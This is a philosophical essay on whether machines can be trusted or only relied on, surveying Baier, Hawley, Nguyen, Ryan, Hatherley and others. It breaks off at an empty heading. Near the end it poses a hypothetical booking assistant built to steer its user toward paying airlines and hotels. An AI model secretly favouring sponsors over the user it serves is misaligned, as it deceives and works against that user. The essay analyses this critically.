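# Trust in machines that cannot be held accountable

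## What is trust, and how does it differ from reliance?

Trust is an attitude a person takes toward someone, or perhaps something, she depends on. It lets people leave their savings, children and bodily safety in the care of others, but exposes them to loss if those others fail them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier complained that moral philosophers had almost nothing to offer on the subject, though psychologists, sociologists and lawyers had discussed it. Philosophers who have studied it since then have focused mostly on trust between people. Some also write about trust in governments, science and robots, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, most would accept these as trust only if they share important features with trust between people. An account of trust in machines therefore has to start with trust between people.

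Suppose a traveller with an early flight sets an alarm clock for half past four and asks a colleague to ring her at the same time. He says he will. In the night the clock's battery dies, and the colleague, though awake at half past four, does not feel like ringing. She misses the flight. The clock and the colleague had the same job. She will replace the clock's battery, but she will want the colleague to explain himself. What did she assume about him that she did not assume about the clock?

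In ordinary English, the verb "trust" covers both trust and reliance. Schneier's *AI and Trust* opens with a list of what he trusted one morning, including his phone to wake him and a driver to get him to the airport. Philosophers mostly prefer a narrower use. They call the one who trusts the "trustor" and the one she trusts the "trustee", and they distinguish trust from reliance, which is acting on the assumption that something will happen or that someone will do something. Most of them think trust is reliance plus a further element, but they disagree about what that element is.

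### Trusting someone to do something

Most philosophers treat trust as a relation with three places: A trusts B to do X. The traveller trusted her colleague to ring at half past four, for example, but may never have trusted him to keep a secret. Baier puts a valued thing in the third place, so that A trusts B with C, as when we leave goods in someone's keeping. Her version makes it clearer that a trustee usually has some discretion in how he looks after C and can overstep it. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, however good his intentions.

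Some philosophers doubt that the three-place form, "A trusts B to do X", is the basic one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports Paul Faulkner's argument that an infant trusts its mother without having any task in mind, so the two-place form, "A trusts B", must come first. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love. Hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as love of her for some particular thing. Katherine Hawley instead builds the two-place form out of the three-place one, so that trusting a person, with no task specified, means relying on her to meet whatever commitments she has. The dispute matters little for machines, because people depend on a machine for some task or range of tasks, and the claim that a machine is trustworthy, with no task attached, is too vague to test.

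Trust is the trustor's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, so either can exist without the other. Trust is justified when the trustor has good reason for it, typically good evidence, and well-grounded when the trustee really is trustworthy in the matter at hand. Suppose the colleague had rung without fail on ten earlier mornings. The traveller's trust was then justified but not well-grounded, because he did not care to ring on the morning that counted. Had she picked a name blindly from the staff list and happened to choose someone conscientious, her trust would have been well-grounded but not justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, justification lowers the danger of trusting, while well-groundedness removes it. Evidence can justify trust, but it cannot guarantee that the trust is well-grounded.

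### Betrayal and disappointment

On Holton's 1994 account, to rely on something happening is to plan on the supposition that it will, and a person can do this while having doubts. The traveller relied on her clock but doubted it enough to ask for a telephone call as well. So someone can rely on a thing while knowing that she is at risk, but if she removes the risk entirely, her reliance does not count as trust. A person who lets a friend drive the car home and then secretly follows him the whole way seems to have stopped trusting him. Yet a parent who takes out extra insurance before lending a teenager the car still trusts the teenager, even though the insurance also reduces the risk. Philosophers have not managed to specify how much checking is incompatible with trust.

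Exposure alone does not amount to trust, since she was also exposed to the clock's failure. Baier distinguishes trust by what failure means for the person who suffers it: "The trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." An alarm clock that breaks may disappoint its owner, but it has not betrayed her, and if she felt betrayed we would think she had misunderstood what a clock is. The colleague who lay awake and let the minute pass did betray her, or at least let her down.

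We can rely on people, as well as things, without trusting them, as two of Baier's examples show. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Had he slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, still less betrayed them, because they relied on him only as they would on a timepiece. In the other example, someone has deliberately poisoned food in a local shop. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there and count on the new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. They still rely on the people around them, though they no longer trust them.

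The mark of trust has to be that the trustee *could* have betrayed it, since not every failure is a betrayal. If an ambulance had taken the colleague to hospital at four o'clock, the traveller would have had no reason to feel betrayed, but she would still have trusted him. What philosophers call therapeutic trust is harder to fit to this test. Parents leave the house to teenagers who may well abuse the privilege, hoping that being trusted will in time make them more responsible. If the teenagers do abuse it, the parents can hardly claim betrayal, since they half expected it, yet "trust" seems the right word for what they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an unusual case and keeps the test for the usual ones, which seems fair.

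Faulkner instead distinguishes two kinds of trust. In "predictive" trust, a person relies on someone and believes that he will perform, so a failure calls only for disappointment. In "affective" trust, she also believes that he ought to perform and will do so for that reason, and only this kind of trust can be betrayed. In Faulkner's terms, the traveller had predictive trust in her clock. But we still need to explain why it makes sense to feel betrayed by the colleague and not by the clock. Baier's test detects this difference but doesn't explain what it consists in.

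### What the further element might be

One answer is that trust has no element beyond reliance. Diego Gambetta defined trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" that another agent will act in a certain way (quoted in an online literature review, *Theoretical Foundations of Trust*). On this kind of view, which Karen Jones calls a risk-assessment view, the traveller trusts her colleague if she thinks he is likely enough to ring, whatever his reasons. This is hard to fault as advice about when to rely on someone. But suppose she thought the call and the alarm were each 95 per cent likely. By Gambetta's measure her attitude to the two was the same, so it cannot explain why she wants an explanation only from her colleague. Critics object more generally that risk-assessment views make no attempt to distinguish trust from mere reliance. A defender could reply that they were never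 meant to, which would be a reason to look elsewhere for an account of betrayal, but not to stop estimating probabilities.

Russell Hardin's "encapsulated interest" account (2002) explains trustworthiness by the trustee's motive. A trustworthy person wants his relationship with the trustor to continue, so he treats her interests as part of his own. The colleague rings because he wants to go on working with her. The account works well when we know little about people beyond what benefits them, as in much of commerce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a sexist employer who treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them. He wants to keep them so that he can daydream about having sex with them. Hardin's definition counts him as trustworthy, because he serves most of the women's interests to preserve the relationship. He is reliable,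 but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

The case seems to work because of a condition Baier mentions almost in passing, that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it. After the discovery, the women might still rely on their employer if they needed the wages, but they would lose their trust.

The element Baier adds to reliance is goodwill. On her first approximation, to trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to ill will, or a lack of goodwill, that he might have toward you but that you do not expect. This explains why the colleague could betray the traveller and a clock could not. She counted on him to care whether she caught the flight, and he turned out not to, but nobody counts on a clock to care. Comedians, advertisers and blackmailers also depend on other people's psychology, but Baier can say that they do not trust their audiences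 or victims, because the attitudes they depend on are not goodwill.

Holton gives a counterexample to the view that trust is reliance on another person's good will. A confidence trickster who asks a kind stranger for money relies on her good will. He expects it to hold and is vulnerable to its limits, since she may refuse, but he is robbing her and does not trust her. So reliance on good will is not enough for trust. It may not be necessary either, because people seem to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel much for them. In 1996, Jones stretched "goodwill" to include conscientiousness and common decency, but she later came to think that the stretched word was a catchall that meant only some positive motive or other, and she gave up the goodwill account.

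To repair the account, Zac Cogley proposed that a trustor believes the trustee *owes* her good will. The trickster doesn't believe his victim owes him good will, so he doesn't count as trusting. The word "owes" matters because expecting that someone will do a thing differs from expecting it of him. Several philosophers have since come to explain betrayal by the second kind of expectation, which they call normative. The traveller, for example, thought that her colleague should ring, not just that he would.

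In a later account (2012), Jones adds that we expect a trustee to respond to the fact that someone is counting on him. The traveller's dependence gives her colleague a reason to ring, and a trustworthy colleague finds that reason compelling. He may act from affection, duty or professional pride, and she need not care which. But he cannot bear her ill will or be indifferent to her, since an indifferent man is unlikely to treat her dependence as a reason to act. This account fits the telephone call well, but it fits less well when the trustee doesn't know that anyone is depending on him, as seems to happen often. Baier observes that people fall asleep on trains, trusting the strangers in the next seats not to take advantage. Those strangers may never have thought about it. If this is trust, it must involve more than responsiveness to being counted on, because people cannot respond to a dependence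 they are unaware of.

Hawley (2014) requires neither the motive nor the awareness. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that he has a commitment to do it and to rely on him to meet it. Her example is a co-worker who misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch. A colleague who relies on him for leftovers goes hungry on a day when there are none, but has no complaint. If the two regularly eat together and discuss the next day's menu, and she remarks how much she looks forward to it, an empty lunchbox calls for an apology. The food, the hunger and the odds could be the same in both versions, but the co-worker has a commitment only in the second. The colleague who said "I will" had one too, whereas Kant, sleeping in, did not. The account also covers distrust of a man who is careless but not suspected of ill will. Hawley can describe this as believing that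 he has a commitment and declining to rely on him to meet it.

Andrew Kirton's 2020 counterexample concerns an enlisted navy man struggling in the water after his ship had sunk. With the officers relatively safe in lifeboats, he trusted the rescuers to ignore their standing commitment to save officers first. They kept the commitment, nearly let him drown, and he felt betrayed. He had trusted them to do the opposite of what they had committed to do. Hawley might answer that the rescuers also had a deeper commitment to help whoever was in most danger. Her notion of commitment allows this, since commitments can be implicit, unwelcome, or conferred by a role. But the broader the notion becomes, the less it helps a trustor work out in advance what she may expect of anyone. Critics had already raised this problem, which the notion of "goodwill" also faced.

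None of these accounts is generally accepted. Some philosophers have concluded that trust is several things and that it is a mistake to look for a single element that distinguishes it from reliance. Still, the accounts that try to explain betrayal all hold that the trustee has, or is taken to have, something the traveller's clock lacks, whether a motive, a sensitivity to being counted on or a commitment. Whether more sophisticated machines also lack it is a separate dispute, and Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* argues for a form of trust that does not require the trusted thing to be an agent.

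### The security engineer's sense

Computer security uses "trust" in a sense that doesn't involve goodwill or commitment. *What Is Security Engineering?* (Anderson, 2020) adopts the US National Security Agency's definition, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. A security policy is a short statement of how a system provides protection. In Anderson's example, someone sees an agency employee selling secret key material to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet. Unless his superiors had authorised the operation, the employee is "trusted but not trustworthy".

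One of Anderson's sample policies illustrates the definition. A bank requires two managers to authorise any transaction over a million dollars. One dishonest manager cannot break that rule, so the bank does not have to trust either manager alone with a large transfer. It does have to trust the software that counts the approvals, because if the software fails, one approval is enough. "Trusted" here describes the software's position in the system, not anyone's attitude towards it, so the software is trusted even if nobody at the bank knows it exists.

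If the traveller had relied only on the clock, it would have been a trusted component of her morning. By also asking for the call, she made sure that neither failure alone could make her miss her flight, and so reduced what she had to trust. An engineer will generally count that as an improvement, but a friend who learns that you have made a second arrangement in case he forgets may be a little hurt.

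Some computer scientists use the word differently from Anderson. A column in Communications of the ACM defines trusting a component as believing that it will behave as expected despite attacks or failures, which is close to Gambetta's definition but adds an adversary. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* calls a system trusted when it can meet its user's security needs, and states that a system "must be trusted for something", which is in effect the three-place form again.

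*On Trust*, a LessWrong post by johnswentworth (2023), is a good test of how much everyday talk about trust the engineer's sense covers, because it starts from phrases he finds baffling, such as "I decided to trust her". He argues that beliefs should follow the evidence, so he doesn't see what there is to decide. His best guess is that trust works like an implicit contract in which you believe what Alice tells you, and if it turns out false you will be angry and probably punish her somehow, which gives her an incentive to tell the truth. He seldom finds this contract worth much. Many people cannot keep their side of it and would breach it by accident, like his mother when she passes on what she read in the news. The terms are rarely explicit, and it takes work to show that a claim was false and to punish anyone for it. Worse, once Alice has given her word, she has a reason to hide the discovery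 that she was wrong. He prefers to ask what process led her to make the claim and whether that process tends to produce true claims.

A reader's comment below *On Trust* introduced the security sense of trust, with Alice now guarding a cookie jar. In this sense, "I decided to trust her" becomes "I assigned Alice to guard the jar by herself", and "they offered me their trust" becomes "they gave me access to the jar". This resolves the puzzle about deciding to trust, since giving someone access is an act, and people can decide to act. The reader concedes that the everyday concept is less clear and mixes giving someone the power to harm you with being comfortable with her having it.

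The concession matters because philosophers have concentrated on the second half. Baier also starts from leaving what one values within the "striking power" of others, which is nearly the engineer's definition, but she then asks what makes a person confident that they will not strike. The security sense covers the exposure but not the confidence. It cannot explain why the traveller resents her colleague, since her flight depended on the clock in the same way. The contract can explain this because it includes resentment, but only by making trust depend on the prospect of punishment.

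For both trust and trustworthiness the philosophers ask that the trustee be competent and willing. With a machine it helps to divide the competence in two and to put the point about willingness negatively, which leaves a person who depends on one with three assumptions:

- The machine can do the task.
- It will do the task consistently.
- It will not deliberately act against her.

The question of accountability is whether she also needs the machine, or someone behind it, to explain what it did and face consequences.

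## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

In 2019 a group of experts convened by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". They wanted both the technology and the people and organisations behind it to be trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the group, called the idea "conceptual nonsense" because he thinks only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) defend the phrase in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, but they first make clear how strong this kind of objection is. If Metzinger is right, calling an AI system *un*trustworthy is also a mistake, like complaining that the number seven isn't green. Philosophers call this a category mistake, which means applying a description to a kind of thing that can neither meet it nor fail to meet it.

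### The category-mistake argument

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, builds the argument from the main philosophical accounts of trust. Slightly compressed, it has five steps:

1. A person who trusts someone to do something is confident that he will do it, thinks him competent to do it, and is vulnerable if he does not.
2. He can also betray her, whereas something she merely relies on can only disappoint her.
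3. He can betray her only if she expects him to act out of goodwill towards her, or because of a commitment to her that he is responsible for keeping.
4. A machine has no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility.
5. So a person can rely on a machine, but cannot trust it.

Machines easily satisfy step 1. A passenger in a self-driving car may be confident that it will get her home, and she is vulnerable if it doesn't. Many people are wary of AI, as people once were of trains and telephones. Ryan treats competence mostly as an engineering problem, since chess programs were poor in the early 1990s and are now very good.

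He supports step 2 with the examples of a computer that won't start, a lift that is out of order and a dog that tears up the sofa while its owner is at work, none of which has betrayed anyone. He also uses Herman Tavani's story about a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot, which refuses to drive through a red light when Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but concedes that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, because its programming left it no alternative. The story may not help much, because a human chauffeur who refused the same order out of concern for his passengers would not obviously have betrayed them either.

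Step 3 must answer the risk-assessment view, which holds that trusting someone is just judging him likely enough to perform. On this view, a machine can be trusted. Ryan replies that the view describes reliance, not trust. Following Onora O'Neill, he observes that competent people who share the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is but may still differ over whether to trust him. People can also trust someone with a poor record, as the parties to an amnesty or a peace treaty often must. This is good evidence that trust differs from estimated reliability, but it doesn't show what accounts for the difference. Goodwill and commitment are only the candidates that philosophers of trust between people have proposed.

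Step 4 combines two claims, that a machine cannot care and that it is not a fit subject of blame. Engineers can program a system to display concern, but if the system feels nothing, then nothing matters to it, including the fact that someone is counting on it. As for blame, Ryan thinks that when a self-driving car's software causes a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility on the grounds that the car made its own decision. He fears that talk of trustworthy AI will help companies do that. The fear is reasonable, but it is a reason not to *treat* machines as responsible. Showing that they could not be responsible requires a separate argument.

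He also limits the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems that people design and use for specific tasks, because he regarded general AI as speculative. A chatbot that drafts legal letters and plans holidays does not fit that description well. Its breadth does not refute step 4, since a system can do many things without caring about any of them. But anyone who applies the argument to such a system needs to defend step 4 again for that system.

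Tavani and Jeff Buechner suggest that someone who buys at auction on eBay trusts a whole network of people and machines, including its software. Ryan replies with one of their own examples, in which a passenger who gets poor service on a flight may resent the airline without resenting any particular member of staff. Trust in the whole, likewise, need not extend to each part. On this view, the buyer trusts eBay to deal with fraud but only relies on its algorithms.

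The argument is valid. Its opponents mostly reject the claim that trust always requires goodwill, and few of them think that present machines have it. Ordinary usage won't settle whether trust always requires goodwill, because it doesn't distinguish trust from reliance.

### What reliance leaves out

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, agrees with Ryan that AI can be relied on but not trusted, and asks what this would mean for patients. In one of his examples, a burglar named Stan has seen a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month and relies on her to do it again. In another, Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, is confident that his doctor of fifteen years can somehow relieve his latest symptoms. On the accounts Hatherley considers, only Brendan's confidence is trust, because he believes his doctor has the right motives or thinks she ought to help him. Hatherley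 compares trusting an AI system to trusting the sun to rise. The system has no motives, and if its misdiagnosis killed a patient, people would blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital.

The comparison with the sun goes a little too far. Nobody built the sun to rise, so it cannot malfunction, whereas a diagnostic system has a job to do. Its users can predict that it will give correct diagnoses, and they can also treat correct diagnosis as a standard it should meet, without holding it to a duty.

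Hatherley thinks that little would change if AI remained a tool like the stethoscope, because patients would still trust the doctor who interpreted the results. But if a system became better than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, he thinks doctors would be obliged to defer to it, and their patients would depend on something they could not trust. Patients' relationships with their doctors might suffer even if their diagnoses improved. Hatherley values the relationship for its own sake, and he also points out that patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, disclose sensitive information and keep to a treatment.

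Not all of this would necessarily disappear. He lists benefits of trusting doctors, but confidence in an accurate machine might produce some of them too. A doctor who defers to a system still has to choose it, notice when a patient differs from the people it was tested on, and explain the result. Brendan could trust her with those jobs. Hatherley's worry is more serious if hospitals take those jobs away from doctors too.

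One could also argue that reliability is all a user needs. People often judge by character when they have no record to go by. Someone who asks a neighbour to give her cat its injections may not know how good he is with a syringe, but she knows that he is careful and will ring the vet if he is unsure. If engineers have tested a diagnostic system on thousands of scans with known diagnoses, its users have a record and don't need character as a substitute.

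A radiologist who uses an AI system to read scans has to accept its findings when they are right and overrule them when they are wrong. Giving the system a good character would not solve this problem, because she still would not know whether the shadow on a particular scan is a tumour. A well-calibrated confidence score would help her more. If about 80 per cent of the findings with a score of 80 per cent turn out to be correct, she can use the score to help decide how closely to look. An accurate explanation of which features of the scan led to the finding would also help.

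This argument is strong where testers can compare a system's answers with known correct ones and where new questions resemble the tested ones. It is weaker for a system that advises someone on whether to leave her job, since there may never be an agreed right answer. It also depends on treating every failure as an error. A low error rate doesn't obviously address a person's worry that a system might deliberately act against her.

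### The rope and the ground

Nguyen can grant that machines lack goodwill and commitments, because he locates what trust adds to reliance in the person who trusts. On his account, to trust something is to rely on it while putting the question of whether it will perform out of mind. A person walking on an ordinary pavement thinks about something else, but in a muddy field full of gopher holes she examines the ground before each step. She relies on the ground in both places, since she puts her weight on it, but she trusts only the pavement.

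Climbers show the same difference. A novice halfway up a wall already depends on the rope for her life. She may have read that modern ropes do not break in normal use and still be unable to stop worrying about hers. One training method has climbers jump off repeatedly from just above their last anchor point until they are bored, then do the same from a little higher. The experienced climber relies on the rope no more than the novice does, but she no longer thinks about it, so she can attend to the climb.

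Nguyen defines trusting X to do P as having an attitude of not questioning that X will do it. In his account, this attitude has two layers, a disposition to accept immediately that X will do P and a disposition to deflect questions about that acceptance. He models this structure on Richard Holton's account of a resolution, which consists of an intention to do something and a second intention not to let the first be deflected. Trust and resolutions also serve a similar purpose, since people have limited attention and cannot think about anything difficult if they keep reconsidering everything else.

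Trust in this sense comes in degrees, and strong enough evidence can defeat it. A person can also trust something while asking general questions about it. A psychologist who studies the failings of human memory still trusts her own if she does not stop to wonder whether she really had toast for breakfast. Distrust is an active disposition to question, as when walking on icy ground. Nguyen illustrates the neutral state between the two with a hiking path. He may walk along it for a while without thinking about it, but he does not resist thinking about it once it gets bumpy.

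His account covers people as well as objects. After another driver hit him head-on, Nguyen lost his trust in other drivers. He relied on them as much as before and thought no worse of the average driver's goodwill, but he could not stop being suspicious of them. If he has described himself correctly, his case is a problem for the view that trust between people consists entirely in beliefs about their goodwill, because he lost his trust without changing those beliefs.

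Nguyen still accepts Baier's test, under which trust is present when a failure can feel like betrayal. He collects reports of people feeling betrayed by things, including a woman who survived an earthquake and described betrayal by the ground as feeling like "the ultimate treachery". But such feelings could be confused, so he also needs to explain why they might be appropriate.

Nguyen starts his explanation with the way people speak of their hands or their memory betraying them. A person's memory makes no commitments and has no goodwill toward anyone, but she has built it into nearly everything she does, and when it fails, a part of her has stopped working with the rest. Nguyen thinks that people bring outside things into their agency in a similar way, by letting them guide thought and action without checking them. He and his wife keep a shared shopping list on their phones, and in the shop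 he buys whatever is on it, much as he would act on his own memory of deciding to buy milk. When something a person relies on in this way fails, she feels alienated from what she had taken to be part of herself. Nguyen calls this a type of betrayal, "or at least close neighbor" to it.

Sanford Goldberg has suggested roughly that, when an object is designed, the feeling is really aimed at its manufacturer. Nguyen replies that a climber with an old rope wants to know whether the rope is still sound after the use it has had, not what the company intended. Goldberg's suggestion also can't explain the same feeling toward the ground, which has no manufacturer.

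### Trust or only habit?

Nguyen's second layer separates trusting the rope from merely being used to it: someone who trusts resists questioning, and someone with a mere habit need not. The experienced climber might seem to have only a habit, since the training method works by repetition and boredom, but repetition may also produce trust. Someone who walks the hiking path out of habit starts thinking as soon as there is a reason to, whereas someone who trusts the pavement is not troubled by one uneven slab.

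The second layer fits some of his other examples less well. He counts his toddler's readiness to eat whatever he is given as a clear case of trust. But a child who has never wondered about his food has no evident disposition to deflect questions about it. Either the child does not yet trust in the full two-layered sense, or the second layer matters less than the definition suggests, which would make it harder to exclude habit.

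The link between trust and betrayal is also looser than it first appears. Nguyen says he would be deeply annoyed if his bookshelf collapsed but would not feel betrayed, because the shelf is not integrated into his agency as his car's steering is. Yet most people never question whether a shelf will hold, so by his definition they trust it, even though by his description they would not feel betrayed if it failed. Integration therefore explains the feeling of betrayal, and a person can stop questioning a thing without integrating it to that extent. Nguyen could reply that trust comes in degrees and the shelf is a weak case, but Baier's betrayal test would then detect only the stronger cases.

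Kant's neighbours raise a different difficulty. Baier introduced them as people who merely relied on him. But Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, points out that if they set their clocks by his walk without giving it a thought, they trusted him on Nguyen's unquestioning account. Emma Gordon has described reverse cases, in which people seem to trust someone while continuing to monitor him. Nguyen does not mean his account to replace the others. He thinks there are at least two forms of trust, both ways of extending what one can do, so he can say that the neighbours had one form without the other. That seems acceptable, though it means we can no longer ask whether they trusted Kant without saying in which sense.

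The account describes something more than habit or reliance alone, but it does not show that every case of this can involve betrayal.

### Does the account justify trust?

Nguyen gives a good reason for having the unquestioning attitude towards some things: nobody could function without it. But we can't use this reason to decide which things. The climber's reason for trusting her rope is the evidence that such ropes hold and that nothing has damaged this one. A person could have the same attitude towards a rotten rope, so to find out whether the climber's attitude is justified, we have to go back to capability and reliability.

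The attitude also has a drawback that a careful estimate of reliability does not, because someone disposed to deflect questions will deflect some good ones. With a rope this may do little harm, because ropes wear gradually and climbers can inspect them, but software can change overnight without looking any different. Nguyen makes this point about Google Search, which its engineers assemble from many components and keep revising, so the thing a person came to trust may not be the thing she is now using. She has trained herself not to ask whether the evidence that once justified her trust is out of date.

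He therefore proposes extending the idea of gullibility beyond believing whatever people say. A technologically gullible person builds each new device into her life before considering its effects. The broader idea covers dangers that have little to do with error. A fitness tracker might count every step correctly, yet its owner might start walking to improve her score, a change in motive that she could not discover by checking the count.

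Nguyen's justification for feeling betrayed is less secure. He argues that it is appropriate to reproach our own parts because they are supposed to work as parts of a whole. A failing memory does fall short of what a memory is for, but the traveller let down by her colleague wanted an explanation from him, and nobody can want an explanation from her own memory. Perhaps the two reactions are similar enough to both be called feelings of betrayal. Nguyen says he is much more confident that the unquestioning attitude exists than he is of the details.

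### Could anyone distrust a machine?

According to Viehoff, critics of trust in machines face a further problem. If machines are the wrong kind of thing to trust, they are also the wrong kind of thing to distrust. A person who suspects that a company's system does not serve her could then only decide not to rely on it. Viehoff thinks she also needs to be able to distance herself from it emotionally, and perhaps to be angry with it, particularly when the system is hard to understand, belongs to a large corporation and is difficult to avoid.

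He arrives at this by asking instead which concept of trust it would be best to have, since people have some control over the concepts they use. He compares agent-centred concepts with broader ones by whether they separate trust from reliance, explain what trust does for people, make sense of the feelings that follow when trust fails, and allow for distrust. He finds that neither kind would be clearly better if everyone used one concept consistently and knew which it was.

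On betrayal, Viehoff defends the broader concepts by pointing out that failures of trust between people often produce something milder. A student who misses an online appointment leaves his teacher slightly annoyed. Viehoff suggests that the milder cases and full betrayal both involve the sudden reversal of a settled attitude, which a violinist whose bow fails during a concert also experiences. This seems to concede too much, because the traveller might have been just as surprised by the clock as by her colleague, and surprise does not account for why she wanted an explanation only from the colleague.

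The critics worry mainly about people who use the word "trust" inconsistently. Such people may call a system trustworthy because it works, and then half-consciously suppose that it cares about them or can take the blame. Viehoff doubts that this confusion is common. He cites evidence that people willing to judge AI in terms of trust are no more likely than others to hold it fully morally responsible. But he accepts that people may find it hard to stop associating trust with care and responsibility. He claims that being able to express distrust is probably worth the risk of confusion, though he admits that this is partly an empirical guess.

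The agent-centred view may not lose this ability. Someone can rely on a system while checking its every result, as a walker does in the muddy field, and Ryan can describe this as wary reliance. She can also distrust the company that runs the system. But she can't call the *system* untrustworthy, and that could matter in public argument, where "I don't rely on it" sounds like a personal preference. Viehoff suggests that saying "I distrust it" can put pressure on designers because it shows them that people are holding the product to a standard. Saying "I distrust the people who built it" would seem to apply at least as much pressure, unless the speaker doesn't know who they are.

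Several philosophers have tried to define a kind of trust that can apply to machines without attributing motives to them. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues define a simple form of trust as relying on something without seeking further information about whether it can do the job, which is close to Nguyen's view without the second layer. On Philip Nickel's stricter account, a hospital that lets a diagnostic system exercise discretion trusts the system if it expects the system to serve its purpose and thinks that it ought to, while any blame for failure goes to the designer. Viehoff has some sympathy for this halfway position but also raises the best objection to it, which is that people who feel betrayed by the designer probably trusted the designer rather than the system.

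Zanotti and colleagues agree with the critics that a machine cannot have the trustworthiness of a person, but they also reject attempts to reduce trustworthiness to performance. One such attempt, which Juan Durán and others call computational reliabilism, sets out conditions under which an algorithm is reliable enough for its output to count as trustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues object that purely epistemic accounts cannot distinguish a trustworthy system from a merely reliable one. They propose a separate notion of trust for AI, which shares a core with trust between people and includes the values that go into a system's design and use.

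Suppose an employer that used to turn women away trains a program to pick out applicants like those it hired before. The program may do this very reliably. "Reliable" sounds like praise, but the proposal would at least stop anyone from calling the program trustworthy on that basis. Ryan would presumably say that the employer is at fault for setting the task, which is true, and that "reliable but unfair" describes the program well enough.

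### What a user should do differently

Some of this dispute is about the word "trust". Suppose a driver has stopped checking the route her navigation app gives her. Ryan would say that she relies on the app and Nguyen that she trusts it, but both could tell her to look up if it directs her towards a flooded road, and both could hold the company responsible if the map was wrong. Whether Kant's neighbours trusted him is also a question about the word. A reader's answer to these questions need not change how they use a machine.

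Other disagreements do affect what she should do. Telling a colleague that she is counting on him gives him a reason to perform, and trusting him may make him more trustworthy. If Ryan is right that being counted on cannot matter to a machine, she has no such reason to trust one in the hope that it will improve. Telling a chatbot that a job is important might still change its output, but she would have to try it to find out.

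When a colleague says "I will", he makes a commitment. A chatbot can produce the same words, but if it cannot make commitments, its record of keeping its word is the only reason to rely on them. A user who thinks a chatbot can make commitments has grounds for relying on its promise even if it has no record.

Hatherley's argument could affect how a patient chooses between a more accurate system on its own and a slightly less accurate doctor. If trust is valuable in itself and only the doctor can be trusted, some loss of accuracy might be worth accepting. If only reliability matters, the patient should choose the system.

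Nguyen's account is relevant to when a driver should stop checking her app. She cannot check everything, so she will probably stop questioning it at some point, whether or not anyone calls this trust. She will then tend to overlook small signs of trouble, so she would do well to decide in advance when to look again, for instance after each update, rather than wait until she has a doubt.

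## What does a person assume when trusting a machine?

A driver who follows her navigation app without checking it assumes that it is free of three faults. The app may have no map of the new road system, so it cannot route her through the town at all. It may have the map but lose its signal now and then. Or it may work perfectly but send her past a petrol station whose owner pays the app's maker for passing traffic.

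*Capability* is whether a machine can do a task at all, under favourable conditions. *Reliability* is how often it does the task across the conditions in which people use it, assuming that it is capable and is not working against them. *Deliberate betrayal* is when a machine acts against the person who depends on it, and selects that action for what it will achieve rather than by error. Testers can measure capability and reliability, but in different ways. It is harder to say when a machine has selected an action in this sense, but the clearest cases are those in which somebody built it to do so.

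### Three booking assistants

Suppose the traveller who missed her flight lets an AI assistant book her next trip. The first one she tries applies the airlines' rules correctly, finds sensible connections and is unbiased. But it sometimes reads "5/6" as 5 June and sometimes as 6 May, so it books about one trip in ten for the wrong month. It is capable and does not work against her, but it is erratic.

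She switches to an assistant that behaves the same way every time, booking the cheapest fare on the page. It cannot look up visa rules, so when the cheapest route goes through a country that requires a transit visa, it books her a flight she cannot board. The assistant is consistent but not competent to book this trip, so asking it again won't help.

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant whose user thinks of it as something like a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her. The assistant may be able to find the hotel she would like best, and may never get a date wrong, but its developers designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access to her.

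The traveller has to check something different in each case. She can catch the erratic assistant's mistakes by reading the dates before she confirms, and with the cheapest-fare assistant she can look up visas herself. The sponsored assistant will get the dates and visas right, so to discover the problem she would have to compare its hotels with the ones it left out, or find out who pays its developers.

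*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) makes a similar argument about people at work. It divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, and holds that each "may vary independently of the others", although the three can be related. In the paper's example, an employee wonders how far to trust a possible mentor who is very able and well known for his integrity but has no particular attachment to her. If she tells him about her mistakes, he may use the information to help the company at her expense.

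Capability and reliability are somewhat hard to separate. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that asking whether a system is reliable plausibly assumes that it has some capability. The cheapest-fare assistant is reliable at finding the cheapest fare, but it cannot be reliable at checking visas because it cannot check them at all. So whether we call a machine incapable or unreliable depends partly on how we describe its task.

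The description of the task also helps with a harder case from the same paper. A regular army unit fighting another army might find a highly lethal drone very trustworthy because it is capable and reliable at killing enemies. A peacekeeping force might find the same drone deeply untrustworthy, even though it has not malfunctioned or turned on them. Their task includes restraint, and the drone is not up to that task, so we don't need a fourth thing to explain their distrust.

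### How other lists divide trust

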